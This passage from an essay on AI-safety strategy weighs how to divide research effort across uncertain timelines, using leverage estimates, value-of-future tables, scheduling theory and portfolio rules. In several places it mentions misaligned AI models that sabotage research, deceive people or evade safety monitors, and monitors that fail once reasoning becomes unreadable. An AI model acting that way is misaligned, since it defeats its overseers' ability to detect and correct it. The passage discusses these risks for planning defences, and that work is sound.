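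Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic formula hides this disagreement because it assumes that every doubling of effort has the same effect. That assumption is reasonable when a problem's difficulty is almost completely unknown, but it is wrong if the early scenario leaves less time than even the easiest version of the problem requires, because one more researcher then achieves nothing.

### What Forethought adds

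In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill accept that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But they argue that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understand the problem. They also consider how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, a factor the other arguments leave out.

The argument about resources is weaker than it first appears, because with logarithmic returns a group's influence depends on its share of the total effort. According to the note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035. But if everyone else's resources grew at the same rate, its influence on the outcome would stay the same. If it grew by 10% a year while the field as a whole grew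 by 30%, it would have only about a quarter of its original share after eight years. Waiting to grow therefore helps only those who expect to grow faster than the field, or who will learn to spend much better in the meantime.

The argument about understanding doesn't have this problem. A world that reaches automated AI research in 2035 or 2045 will have had 8 or 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy, perhaps with help from today's AI. Taylor and MacAskill point out that some plausible dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, have received in-depth public analysis only in the last few years. Given another decade, people may find much better ways to deal with them.

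To include the value of the future, the note divides useful work into two kinds. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and $W$ the value of the future if people avoid one. Then

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta P \times W \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{trajectory impact} = P \times \Delta W$$

The monitor is mainly meant to raise $P$, whereas preventing a small group from using AI to seize power would raise $W$. Preventing a takeover is worth less if the survivors would probably waste the future, so even a team that works only on preventing takeover needs an estimate of $W$ for each date.

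Taylor and MacAskill each made such an estimate for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. They assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and multiplied the chances of getting past four obstacles. Each chance is conditional on avoiding takeover and getting past the obstacles above it in the table. The first figure in each pair is Taylor's and the second is MacAskill's.

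| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think carefully, and trade well with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
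| Published value of the future, $W$ | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both authors give the highest value to 2035. An early date brings faster and more chaotic change, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. A late date makes it more likely that China will lead, and both authors put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% in that case.

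Taylor's figures imply that the future is worth 29% more if automation comes by the end of 2035 than if it comes by the end of 2027, and MacAskill's imply 54% more. If someone could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, their work would achieve more in the 2027 scenario only if it lowered the risk there by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill). These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. A planner who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely would need a reduction of about 2.6 or 3.1 points to prioritize the 2027 scenario.

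The comparison with 2045 is less reliable. The note puts the 2035 future 93% above the 2045 one on Taylor's figures and 58% above it on MacAskill's. But Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can pass the thresholds and should aim at short timelines, because skilled people will then be scarcer than money. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, whereas a slower transition might let funders hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control. For work on the value of the future, they tentatively favour dates around 2045, because a takeover is less likely by default on longer timelines.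 They aren't sure this work would also be easier then, since the safety community may have less influence if governments or Chinese companies run the leading projects. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney likewise argues that people should specialise in different timelines even when they agree on the probabilities.

The authors call their note rough and several of their numbers "illegible guesses". They initially expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, but changed their minds, largely because of China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to put the highest value on the shortest timelines. Their absolute estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of nearly five, but only the ratios between dates affect the choice, and their ratios are fairly close.

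Ratios of 1.3 to 1.5 are also small compared with the factor of 10 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave for differences in total effort. If early scenarios are several times more neglected, the value of the future will seldom change the conclusion for someone who can act in time. It matters more for funders, whose money is harder to use quickly.

As of December 2026, the team has about a year to produce something usable in the 2027 scenario. Neither version of the monitor would be ready in time, so the scenario's high leverage doesn't make either one more valuable. Detailed plans built on techniques that already work could be ready sooner, and Forethought suggests they would be especially valuable in that scenario.

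Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is increasing its spending now rather than waiting for 2035. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports that it committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This contradicts Forethought less than it seems to, because an organisation that grows now can help if AI comes early and can also use a larger budget well in 2035.

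### Levin's weighted distribution

Levin takes the share of decision importance that Greenblatt endorsed for each period and multiplies it by a guess at how much extra work achieves in that period, relative to 2029–2036.

| Period | Share of importance | Multiplier | Product | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
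| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The period before 2029 goes from least to most important, and the period after 2036 does the reverse.

The weighting makes a large difference to the value of rushing the monitor. Suppose the importance before 2029 is spread evenly over the 24 months of 2027 and 2028. Rushing makes the monitor usable in March 2028 instead of September 2028, so it covers an extra quarter of that period. Those six months account for a little under 4% of the total importance without leverage, and 11% with Levin's multipliers.

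Levin warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question, in a survey that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran among its staff in 2024. He thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones. Other multipliers change the weighted shares as follows.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
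|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2/3, 1, 1, 2/3 | 12% | 31% | 24% | 33% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 10, 1, 1, 1/10 | 75% | 13% | 10% | 2% |

The row with 2/3 at both ends roughly represents the view of someone who accepts Forethought's estimates of the future's value but thinks extra work lowers the risk equally in every period. On this view, the years before 2029 get the least weight. So the choice of multipliers can change that period's share of the total from an eighth to three quarters, a wider range than most disagreements about the forecasts would produce.

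Some decisions come out the same despite this uncertainty. In Levin's example of the two-year policy degree, a person who starts work at once gains the 15 points of importance before 2029, times the multiplier $m$ for that period. Someone who takes the degree instead gains an extra 40% on the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18 points. Starting at once is better if $15m$ exceeds 18, which means any multiplier above 1.2. Levin's estimate of 3 could therefore be more than double the true value without changing the answer. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to break even. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't matter, because the example assumes that the degree has no effect by then.

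Levin adds that a degree is a fairly flexible investment, since it is still useful if AI arrives later than expected. Research designed for a distant scenario is riskier, because more people will eventually work on that scenario and the research may rest on wrong guesses about what AI will look like.

### What data could pin leverage down

One can test Levin's multipliers against the growth of the field. If yearly effort has long grown at a steady rate $g$ and continues to, the total done to date grows at the same rate. With logarithmic returns, neglectedness alone then gives extra work $(1+g)^T$ times as much leverage for one deadline as for another $T$ years later. Deadlines at the end of 2028, 2032 and 2040 can represent Levin's periods. A multiplier of 3 for the first deadline relative to the second implies growth of about 32% a year. A multiplier of 1/3 for the third relative to the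 second implies only about 15%.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the best public headcount. It estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on related work such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical staff grew at a fitted rate of 21% a year, which gives multipliers of about 2.1 for the early period and 1/4.6 for the late one. With Greenblatt's shares, these multipliers put 37% of the weight before 2029 and 10% after 2036. On this evidence, Levin's early multiplier is a little high, and his late one gives too much weight to distant years unless growth slows a lot.

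The estimates of each organisation's size come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50–100%. An undercount of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect the multipliers, because they depend only on growth. But the analysis also assumes that each organisation has had its present size since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety staff as far back as 2010. This does affect the multipliers, because it inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was.

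Spending has grown much faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updates regularly, lists the main philanthropic funders. Their spending totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, two funders have no figure for 2025, and many of the numbers are guesses. Even so, philanthropic spending seems to have roughly tripled in a year. Effort can't have grown as much, since some of the money pays for higher salaries or for work over several years. But Levin's 2024 survey predates most of this growth, so the years before 2029 are probably less neglected than its respondents expected.

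Later years may be even more crowded. The technology news site TNW describes a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out 10% a year would produce $37 billion a year in new giving. Giving 5% of that to AI safety would match the total that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. The projection depends on the valuations of AI companies, so the money could fail to appear. For the reason given earlier, a planner should average the leverage in the two cases, not the amounts of money.

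Totals also leave out who is working on what. Only work that people can use by an early deadline counts towards it, so a ten-year research programme contributes little. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each range of timelines. A funder could do this by asking its grantees when they expect their results to be usable, and for which events. It could also ask how much computing power the grantees use to run AI agents that do research, since a headcount leaves this out.

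We can't tell how quickly returns diminish by counting people or money, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his results depended heavily on the logarithmic assumption. If marginal value falls only with the square root of total effort, a tenfold difference in effort changes leverage by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. His median estimates then give 1.04 instead of 3.3, and the direct model no longer favours either scenario.

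## Choosing between work that serves every candidate and work aimed at one

So far the team has only asked how quickly to build its monitor. Building it is specific work, aimed mainly at the full automation of AI research. The team could instead spend the same money on robust work, such as training outside auditors. Auditors are rarely the best tool for any one event, but they would be somewhat useful in most events.

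### The break-even test

Specific work is the better choice when

$$p_s V_s + \sum_{j \neq s} p_j T_j \;>\; \sum_i p_i R_i$$

Here $s$ is the candidate that the specific project aims at, $p_s$ is its probability, and $V_s$ is the project's value if that candidate is decisive. $T_j$ is the value that transfers to another candidate $j$, and $R_i$ is the robust project's value for candidate $i$. The values should already account for leverage and the chance of finishing late, and the two projects should cost the same.

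Suppose the robust project is worth $R$ whatever happens, and the specific one is worth $V$ for its own candidate and $T$ for all the others. The specific project then wins if

$$p_s > \frac{R - T}{V - T}$$

With $V = 100$ and $R = 50$, a specific project that transfers nothing needs a probability above 50%. If it keeps 20 points of its value elsewhere, it needs 37.5%, and if it keeps 40, it needs about 17%. So two people can agree on the probabilities and on what each project is mainly for, and still fund different projects because they disagree about how much value transfers.

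### Projects against candidates

With more than two projects, a table is easier to use than the formula. For each entry, the team assumes that one candidate is decisive, estimates what the finished project would be worth, and multiplies that by the chance that the project is ready in time. The earlier pooled table overstated the monitor's value by giving it 100 points for any event it was finished before. If the monitor is worth 100 points for the automation of AI research and the rushed version has a 70% chance of being ready in time, the entry is 70. The monitor might be worth only 50 points for the handover of safety research to AI systems, with an 80% chance of being ready in time, so that entry is 40.

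The lower value for the handover follows from Google DeepMind's safety plan, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes as two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that shares its developers' aims. Such a model would try its best to align its successor. The second, which includes monitoring, only limits the harm a misaligned model can do. A monitor might stop that model from stealing data but miss subtle sabotage in the research it does, because new research is hard to check.

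The table below merges capability thresholds with decisions to deploy and uses the same weights as before. All the values are invented. The last row is agent foundations, theoretical research on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

| Project | Threshold or deployment (25%) | Automated AI research (30%) | Handover of safety work (20%) | Just before superintelligence (15%) | Anything else (10%) | Expected value |
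|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for coding agents | 20: often too late | 70: watches the agents doing the research | 40: catches cheating better than subtle sabotage | 10: stronger AI may evade it | 15: a law might require it | 37 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 70: show when stricter rules apply | 20: warn that it is close | 20: measure skill, not honesty | 10: probably too easy by then | 30: give lawmakers evidence | 32 |
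| Outside auditors | 40: check developers' own claims | 40: inspect internal use | 40: offer a second opinion on trusting AI | 30: struggle to follow the systems | 50: a regulator could hire them | 39.5 |
| Agent foundations | 0: unfinished | 0: unfinished | 0: unfinished | 10: perhaps partly finished | 15: a long slowdown might leave time | 3 |

The auditors score slightly higher than the monitor. Of the monitor's 37 points, 21 come from the automation of AI research and 16 from everything else, so the scores are close only because the monitor's value partly transfers to the other candidates. If the weight on automation rose from 30% to just over 35%, with the others shrinking in proportion, the monitor would win. The team can't claim to know its weights that precisely, so it should probably decide on other grounds, such as whether its staff are better at building software or at training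 people.

The auditors' steady scores depend on their being able to change what they check. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued against firm safety commitments by AI companies because the best actions keep changing. Shah preferred outside evaluators who study a company in detail and can make nuanced judgements. A fixed checklist would be much more specific than a team of people who can rewrite it. (Shah also warned that outsiders may protect dangerous information less well than a large company does.)

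### How much carries over

Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to stay fairly useful, and to do little harm, if AI takes longer. Work aimed at long timelines seems to him less likely to be useful if AI arrives sooner. This may be partly because a monitor finished in 2028 will still be available in 2035, whereas a programme that needs until 2035 will have produced little of use by 2028.

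Ord doubts that work tailored to today's companies and methods will still fit in 2035. Different companies may lead AI by then, China may be ahead on chips, and the technology may have changed as much as it has since 2017, when there were no large language models. He also thinks being slow reduces a project's value less than people assume. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The book is therefore worth more than a quick project that is sure to be in time if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when it isn't late.

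A reader of Greenblatt's argument also questioned whether short-timeline work does so little harm. The reader pointed out that AI companies use similar reasoning to justify being at the forefront, and then push it forward. If a project speeds up AI development, some of its entries for later candidates may need to be negative.

Google DeepMind's recent work partly supports each side. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains why the company's safety team gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They were the focus of the team's interpretability research in August 2024 but gave mostly negative results on practical tasks. Advice can also reverse. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to models'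 training text so that the models could help with it. Many would now rather filter that research out, because it may teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes.

Shah and Farquhar's team once avoided trying to align current Gemini models, which seemed poor analogies for future dangers. They now think progress on these models has a good chance of transferring directly to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They also want to be prepared if near-future Gemini models do that research themselves.

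That claim is about the next large step, and the evidence for later steps is weaker. Shah thinks success on current systems is not much evidence about superhuman ones, because current systems lack the features that seemed most worrying, such as arguments that people can't follow. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, holds a similar view (Reed, 2026). He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI.

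How well the monitor transfers to later AI may depend more on how much AI has changed than on how many years have passed. The team can estimate this by listing what the monitor depends on. If it relies on an agent's written reasoning, it will be much less useful once models reason in a form that people can't read. Shah and Farquhar value written reasoning highly, but are already preparing to lose it. A record of how agents have tried to deceive people might stay useful for longer than the monitor.

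### Unfinished research that AI could continue

The zeros for agent foundations assume that people have to finish the research themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be valuable, because AI researchers could take it up. People could use the agenda to direct those AIs instead of relying more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct it, so a few years of partial progress may matter even if long timelines are unlikely and the whole programme would take people decades.

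A commenter, Davidmanheim, agreed and added that superintelligence might come long after the first general AI, and that aligning the first general AI wouldn't necessarily align the superintelligence. Another, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines still made such research about 10 times less useful. Working on distant theory leaves less time for policy and the safety of existing systems. If the theory points the wrong way, handing it to AIs could entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have invested in this work would like to believe it still matters.

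Other readers of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked who would tell the AIs to continue the research. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect an agenda, their AIs may never work on it. Its supporters should therefore make it credible, put themselves in a position to supervise AI agents, and leave the engineering until it takes little effort. One reader replied that the leaders' opinions hardly matter, because outsiders can direct publicly available models themselves. Others answered that the companies control most of the computing power and might stop selling access to their best models. Another objection was that the AIs might be misaligned, in which case nobody should trust their work.

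These objections suggest a way to estimate the entry. The value of an unfinished agenda is the value of the finished theory multiplied by three probabilities: that AI researchers are capable and honest enough to complete it, that someone gives them the resources to do so, and that they wouldn't have found the same direction unaided. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. If each is 50%, the product is 12.5%, close to Charbel-Raphaël's tenth.

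Suppose the finished theory would be worth 100 points if either the handover or the run-up to superintelligence is decisive. Raising both entries to 12.5 lifts the row's expected value from 3 points to about 6. Raising both to 100 would lift it only to 36.5, which is still below the monitor and the auditors. On these weights, the argument raises theory's value but can't make it the team's best choice. It could for someone who puts more weight on the later candidates or is unusually good at theory.

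The prospect of AIs doing research also changes which part of the work should come first. One reader concluded that people should start with ways to verify an approach and evidence on whether it could ever work. If developers filter alignment research out of training data, people will have to include the agenda when they assign the work to AIs.

### Work that is useful whenever it stops

The team can organise a project so that it has something usable on any date, rather than choosing a project that suits every event. Computer scientists study this as contract scheduling. A *contract algorithm* is a program whose running time must be set in advance and which may give a meaningless answer if it stops early. To get a usable answer at an unknown time, one can run it repeatedly, allowing more time on each run. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (Angelopoulos, Arsénio and Kamali, 2021)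 studies how to choose the lengths of the runs so that the longest finished run is never too short compared with the ideal, a single run that uses all the time up to the interruption.

The best method is to make each run twice as long as the one before. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 months end in months 1, 3, 7 and 15. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before month 15, for example, the longest finished run is 4 months, while someone who had known the date could have finished a run of almost 15 months. As the runs continue, the ratio of the ideal run to the longest finished run approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so the schedule guarantees at least a quarter of the ideal run. If each run is $b$ times as long as the one before, the limit is $b^2/(b-1)$, which is lowest when $b = 2$ and rises to 4.5 when $b = 3$.

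A forecast of the interruption can improve the ratio without giving up the guarantee. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the runs get ever shorter going back toward the start of the schedule. Every schedule that keeps the guarantee then doubles the length of each successive run, so each run ends when the time elapsed is twice its length. The planner can only shift the end dates. If the forecast is month 24, runs of 3, 6 and 12 months can end in months 6, 12 and 24. The last run is half the ideal 24 months, which gives a ratio of 2, and no schedule with the guarantee can do better.

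If the planner has a distribution instead, the interruption may catch the schedule at any stage. Depending on the shift, the longest finished run is between a quarter and half of the elapsed time. Averaging over all possible shifts, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives

$$\int_0^1 2^{-(1+u)}\,du = \frac{1}{4\ln 2} \approx 0.36$$

This average is the same for every interruption date, so it also holds for any distribution of dates. At least one shift must do as well as the average, so the planner can always achieve a ratio of $4 \ln 2$, or about 2.77. The planner can't do better than this for the worst distribution.

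If we have a list of $k$ possible dates but no probabilities for them, the best worst-case ratio over the list is at most $2^{2-1/k}$. The ratio reaches this limit when the dates are evenly spread through the doubling cycle, so that no single shift suits them all.

| What the planner knows | Guaranteed ratio | Share of the ideal run | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 25% | Worst possible date |
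| One correct date | 2 | 50% | That date |
| A correct distribution | 2.77 | 36% | Expected ideal run divided by expected finished run |
| Two possible dates | 2.83 | 35% | Worst date on the list |
| Three possible dates | 3.17 | 31% | Worst date on the list |
| Six possible dates | 3.56 | 28% | Worst date on the list |

The team's original list of months 12, 18 and 36 is easier to plan for than most because 36 is twice 18. Runs of 4.5, 9 and 18 months would end in months 9, 18 and 36. The worst date would be month 12, when the team would have only the 4.5-month version, a ratio of 2.67 between the months elapsed and the length of the finished run. Planning for month 12 instead would give runs of 6 and 12 months, ending in months 12 and 24, and a worst ratio of 3. With the team's probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the first schedule also has a longer expected finished run, 12.6 months compared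 with 9.

A plan that fits one date so closely is fragile. If the forecast is month 24 and the interruption comes a day earlier, the 12-month run is incomplete and the team has only the 6-month one. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that any schedule that gets the full benefit of a single forecast can lose the entire gain to an arbitrarily small error. The team can protect against small errors by aiming for a slightly earlier date. If it aims for month 22, its longest run is 11 months, and an interruption in month 24 gives a ratio of 2.18. The team loses a little if the forecast is exactly right but keeps most of the gain if the interruption comes up to two months early.

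Planning with a distribution can also make the schedule less fragile. The same researchers showed that small errors in the distribution cause only small losses, though they proved this only for the least helpful distribution, which spreads the interruption between some date and twice that date. The protection comes from allowing for a wide range of dates, so a planner who put nearly all the probability on a single day would have a schedule almost as fragile as before.

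Safety research differs from this model in some ways that make the guarantee too pessimistic. A contract algorithm starts from nothing on each run, but the team can build the 9-month version of its monitor on the 4.5-month one. Value also rarely grows in proportion to time spent. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic example, each doubling of effort added about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, so a quarter of the ideal effort would lower that chance by only 15 points. Several teams can also work in parallel. With two processors running separate schedules, the best guaranteed ratio falls to about 2.6.

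In other ways the model is too optimistic. Every version of the monitor has to be installed, so each run must end about three months before the deadline. Some projects also have no useful short version. An unfinished proof, for example, may establish nothing. A team with such a project can't get the guarantee by changing its schedule, so it might do better to look for a smaller result that it can finish first.

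### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around a similar idea. Shah and colleagues call the approach "anytime", meaning that developers could put it into place at any point. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they focus on measures that fit easily into current AI development. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, although they think it could bring greater benefits.

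The 2025 paper remains the company's main statement of this approach. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar called it the best place to read their team's overall vision. They describe a team that has moved further toward this approach, with more work on current models and on getting safety measures into Google's products, though their summary doesn't use the word "anytime".

An anytime plan protects against an unknown date, but it can still depend on how people build AI. Shah and colleagues expect that if the current way of building AI stalled, their plan would become less relevant but the danger would shrink too. If a different method replaced it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. In the projects table, work of this kind could score well for both early and late automation of AI research but badly for an event that involves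 a new kind of system.

The plan also defers some problems, including new risks from superintelligence, until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. Shah and colleagues expect to see these risks coming because AI abilities tend to grow gradually as developers add computing power and research effort. They allow that progress could still be fast in calendar time, so they also count on AI to speed up safety research. Someone who doubts either assumption has more reason to fund the foundational work that the plan leaves out.

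Even measures that developers can apply quickly need preparation. The team's projects included probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Shah and Farquhar say that installing the probes was complex because they affect many parts of Google's systems, and that it helped to start well before anyone needed them. Installing the monitor will probably be similar. The team could shorten the three-month installation delay by agreeing with developers now on how the monitor will connect, which would help with whichever version the team finishes.

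### Expected value or least regret

The break-even test relies on probabilities that the team may not trust, but *minimax regret* doesn't need them. A project's regret for a given candidate is the gap between its value and the value of the best project on the list. The rule picks the project whose largest regret is smallest. For example, if a threshold or deployment decision proves decisive, the monitor is worth 20 points and the tests are worth 70, so choosing the monitor has a regret of 50.

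| Project | Largest regret | Expected value, automation at 30% | Expected value, automation at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for coding agents | 50 | 37 | 46.4 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 50 | 32 | 28.6 |
| Outside auditors | 30 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| Agent foundations | 70 | 3 | 2.1 |

On the original weights, both rules favour the auditors. If the team comes to believe that automation has a 50% chance of being decisive, the monitor has the higher expected value, but minimax regret still favours the auditors because it does not use probabilities. Leaving them out is reasonable if they are little better than guesses or if the people choosing can't agree on them, but wasteful if the team has good evidence for the 50%.

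Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, a far-fetched event can also change which project it picks. Suppose we add an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, for which the monitor is worth 60 points and the other projects nothing. The expected values barely change, but the auditors' largest regret rises to 60, and minimax regret now picks the monitor. Adding a project that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Without the extra event, a new project worth 100 points for automation and nothing otherwise would also raise the auditors' largest regret to 60 and switch the choice to the monitor.

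Some rules lie between the two. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) describes a method that finds the largest gap between a plan and the ideal, much as minimax regret does. But it lets the planner give less weight to outcomes far from the forecast, so a remote event can't dominate the choice. Another method, *conditional value-at-risk*, averages the results over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total. If the team puts the chance of automation at 50% and looks at the worst quarter of outcomes, treating each table entry as certain, the monitor averages 14 points and the auditors 36. A funder who cared mainly about bad outcomes would choose the auditors, even though the monitor has the higher expected value.

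For a small team, expected value is usually the better rule, because other groups can cover the events the team neglects. Regrets are still worth calculating as a check. The monitor's largest regret comes from thresholds and deployment decisions, many of which will probably occur before month 15. If the team builds the monitor anyway, it could reduce that regret by releasing a simpler version within the first few months.

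## Dividing effort across candidates as a hedge

A small team can leave some events to other groups, but the field as a whole, or a funder that pays for a large part of it, has to decide how many people should prepare for each event.

### When splitting raises expected value

If every extra researcher adds as much as the one before, the field has no reason to split its effort between candidates. Suppose a researcher adds 5 points of expected value by preparing for the automation of AI research and 4 by preparing for a law. Everyone should then work on automation, because each person who moves to the law lowers the total by a point. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, likewise shows that with constant returns, a donor who maximises expected value never strictly prefers to divide the money. Dividing money or effort can be better if returns diminish,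 or if one project changes how much good another can do, as when one charity diagnoses a disease and another cures it.

Returns to safety research probably do diminish. Suppose they are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. Let $x_i$ be the total effort on candidate $i$ by its deadline, $w_i$ its weight and $X$ the effort available. The field then wants to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \ln x_i \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i x_i = X$$

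One more researcher on candidate $i$ adds about $w_i/x_i$. If this figure is higher for one candidate than for another, moving someone to the first raises the total. At the best division it must therefore be the same for all of them. Call it $\lambda$. Then $x_i = w_i/\lambda$, and because the weights add up to one, $\lambda = 1/X$ and

$$x_i = w_i X$$

So each candidate should get a share of the effort equal to its weight. A candidate's weight is its probability times the value of doubling the effort on it, scaled so that the weights add up to one. The weight leaves out neglectedness, which $x_i$ already covers. A planner who used Levin's multipliers as weights would count neglectedness twice.

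Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and the field has 100 researchers, who currently stand at 50, 40 and 10.

| Candidate | Weight | Best number of researchers | Current number | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 25 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.45 | 45 | 40 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | 0.030 |

Roughly the first 17 newcomers should join the third group, even though the second candidate has the largest weight. Later newcomers should divide between the second and third groups. Nobody new should join the first group until the field has doubled to 200 people, when the right number for that group will be 50.

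The current division wastes about a fifth of the field's effort, since 81 researchers divided in the right proportions would achieve as much. Small errors in the weights waste much less. If the true weights were 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, a division of 25, 45 and 30 researchers would still achieve as much as 97 divided ideally. A planner whose weights may be off by ten points can therefore use the rule without much worry.

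The best division also depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| How the value of one more researcher falls | Best division of 100 | Where the next person should go |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0, 100, 0 | Second group |
| With the square root of effort | 18, 57, 25 | Third group |
| In proportion to effort (logarithmic returns) | 25, 45, 30 | Third group |
| With the square of effort | 29, 39, 32 | Third group |

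The advice to the next person is the same in every row except the first, so it is safer to rely on than any exact target for the whole field.

The case for hedging is weaker when work on one candidate also helps with others. If a fifth of each group's work also helped with each of the other candidates, joining the third group would be only 14% better than joining the second, instead of 2.7 times as good. The formula also fails for very small groups, because it assigns enormous value to the first few researchers. If it allots two people to a candidate based on its weight, but the smallest team that could achieve anything is five, the field should consider funding five people or none.

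### One person against the whole field

One researcher hardly changes the numbers in the table, so their returns are almost constant and the argument against splitting applies to them. Someone who divided their time equally between the second and third groups would achieve almost a third less than by working only in the third. The field's hedge comes from different people making different choices. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI, rather than a single strategy for both.

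A large funder is in a different position because its own spending uses up the best opportunities. If it could hire another 100 researchers in the example, it should put 50 in the second group and 50 in the third.

Individuals can still fail to coordinate. Suppose 50 newcomers see the table at the same time and all join the third group. That group would then have 60 people, and the second group would be the better one to join. The right split was 20 newcomers in the second group and 30 in the third. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a more everyday example, in which two friends want to have lunch together but guess wrongly about where the other will go. Good intentions don't prevent this kind of failure, but information does, so the newcomers could choose one after another and keep the count up to date. If they have to choose at once, each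 could pick the second group with a probability of 40% and the third with a probability of 60%, which gives the right split on average.

The best group to join also depends on a person's skills. Someone who would be three times as productive in the second group as in the third should join the second, because an average person's work is only 2.7 times as valuable in the third.

### Whose risk?

Many people would split their effort even with constant returns, because they dislike the risk of achieving nothing. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be decisive, and a unit of effort does 2 units of good if it goes to the decisive one and 1 if it goes to the other. With two units of effort, putting both on one candidate gives an even chance of 4 or 2, while dividing them gives 3 for certain, so the expected value is 3 either way.

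In Buchak's theory, a rational person may give an uncertain gain less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, the concentrated bet is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, and dividing the effort is better. The preference for dividing effort is strongest when one bet succeeds only if the other fails, which is roughly the case for rival candidates for the decisive moment.

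Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects this reasoning for choices that affect others, arguing that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise the expected welfare of others. Snowden allows that donors may have other reasons to support several charities in more realistic situations.

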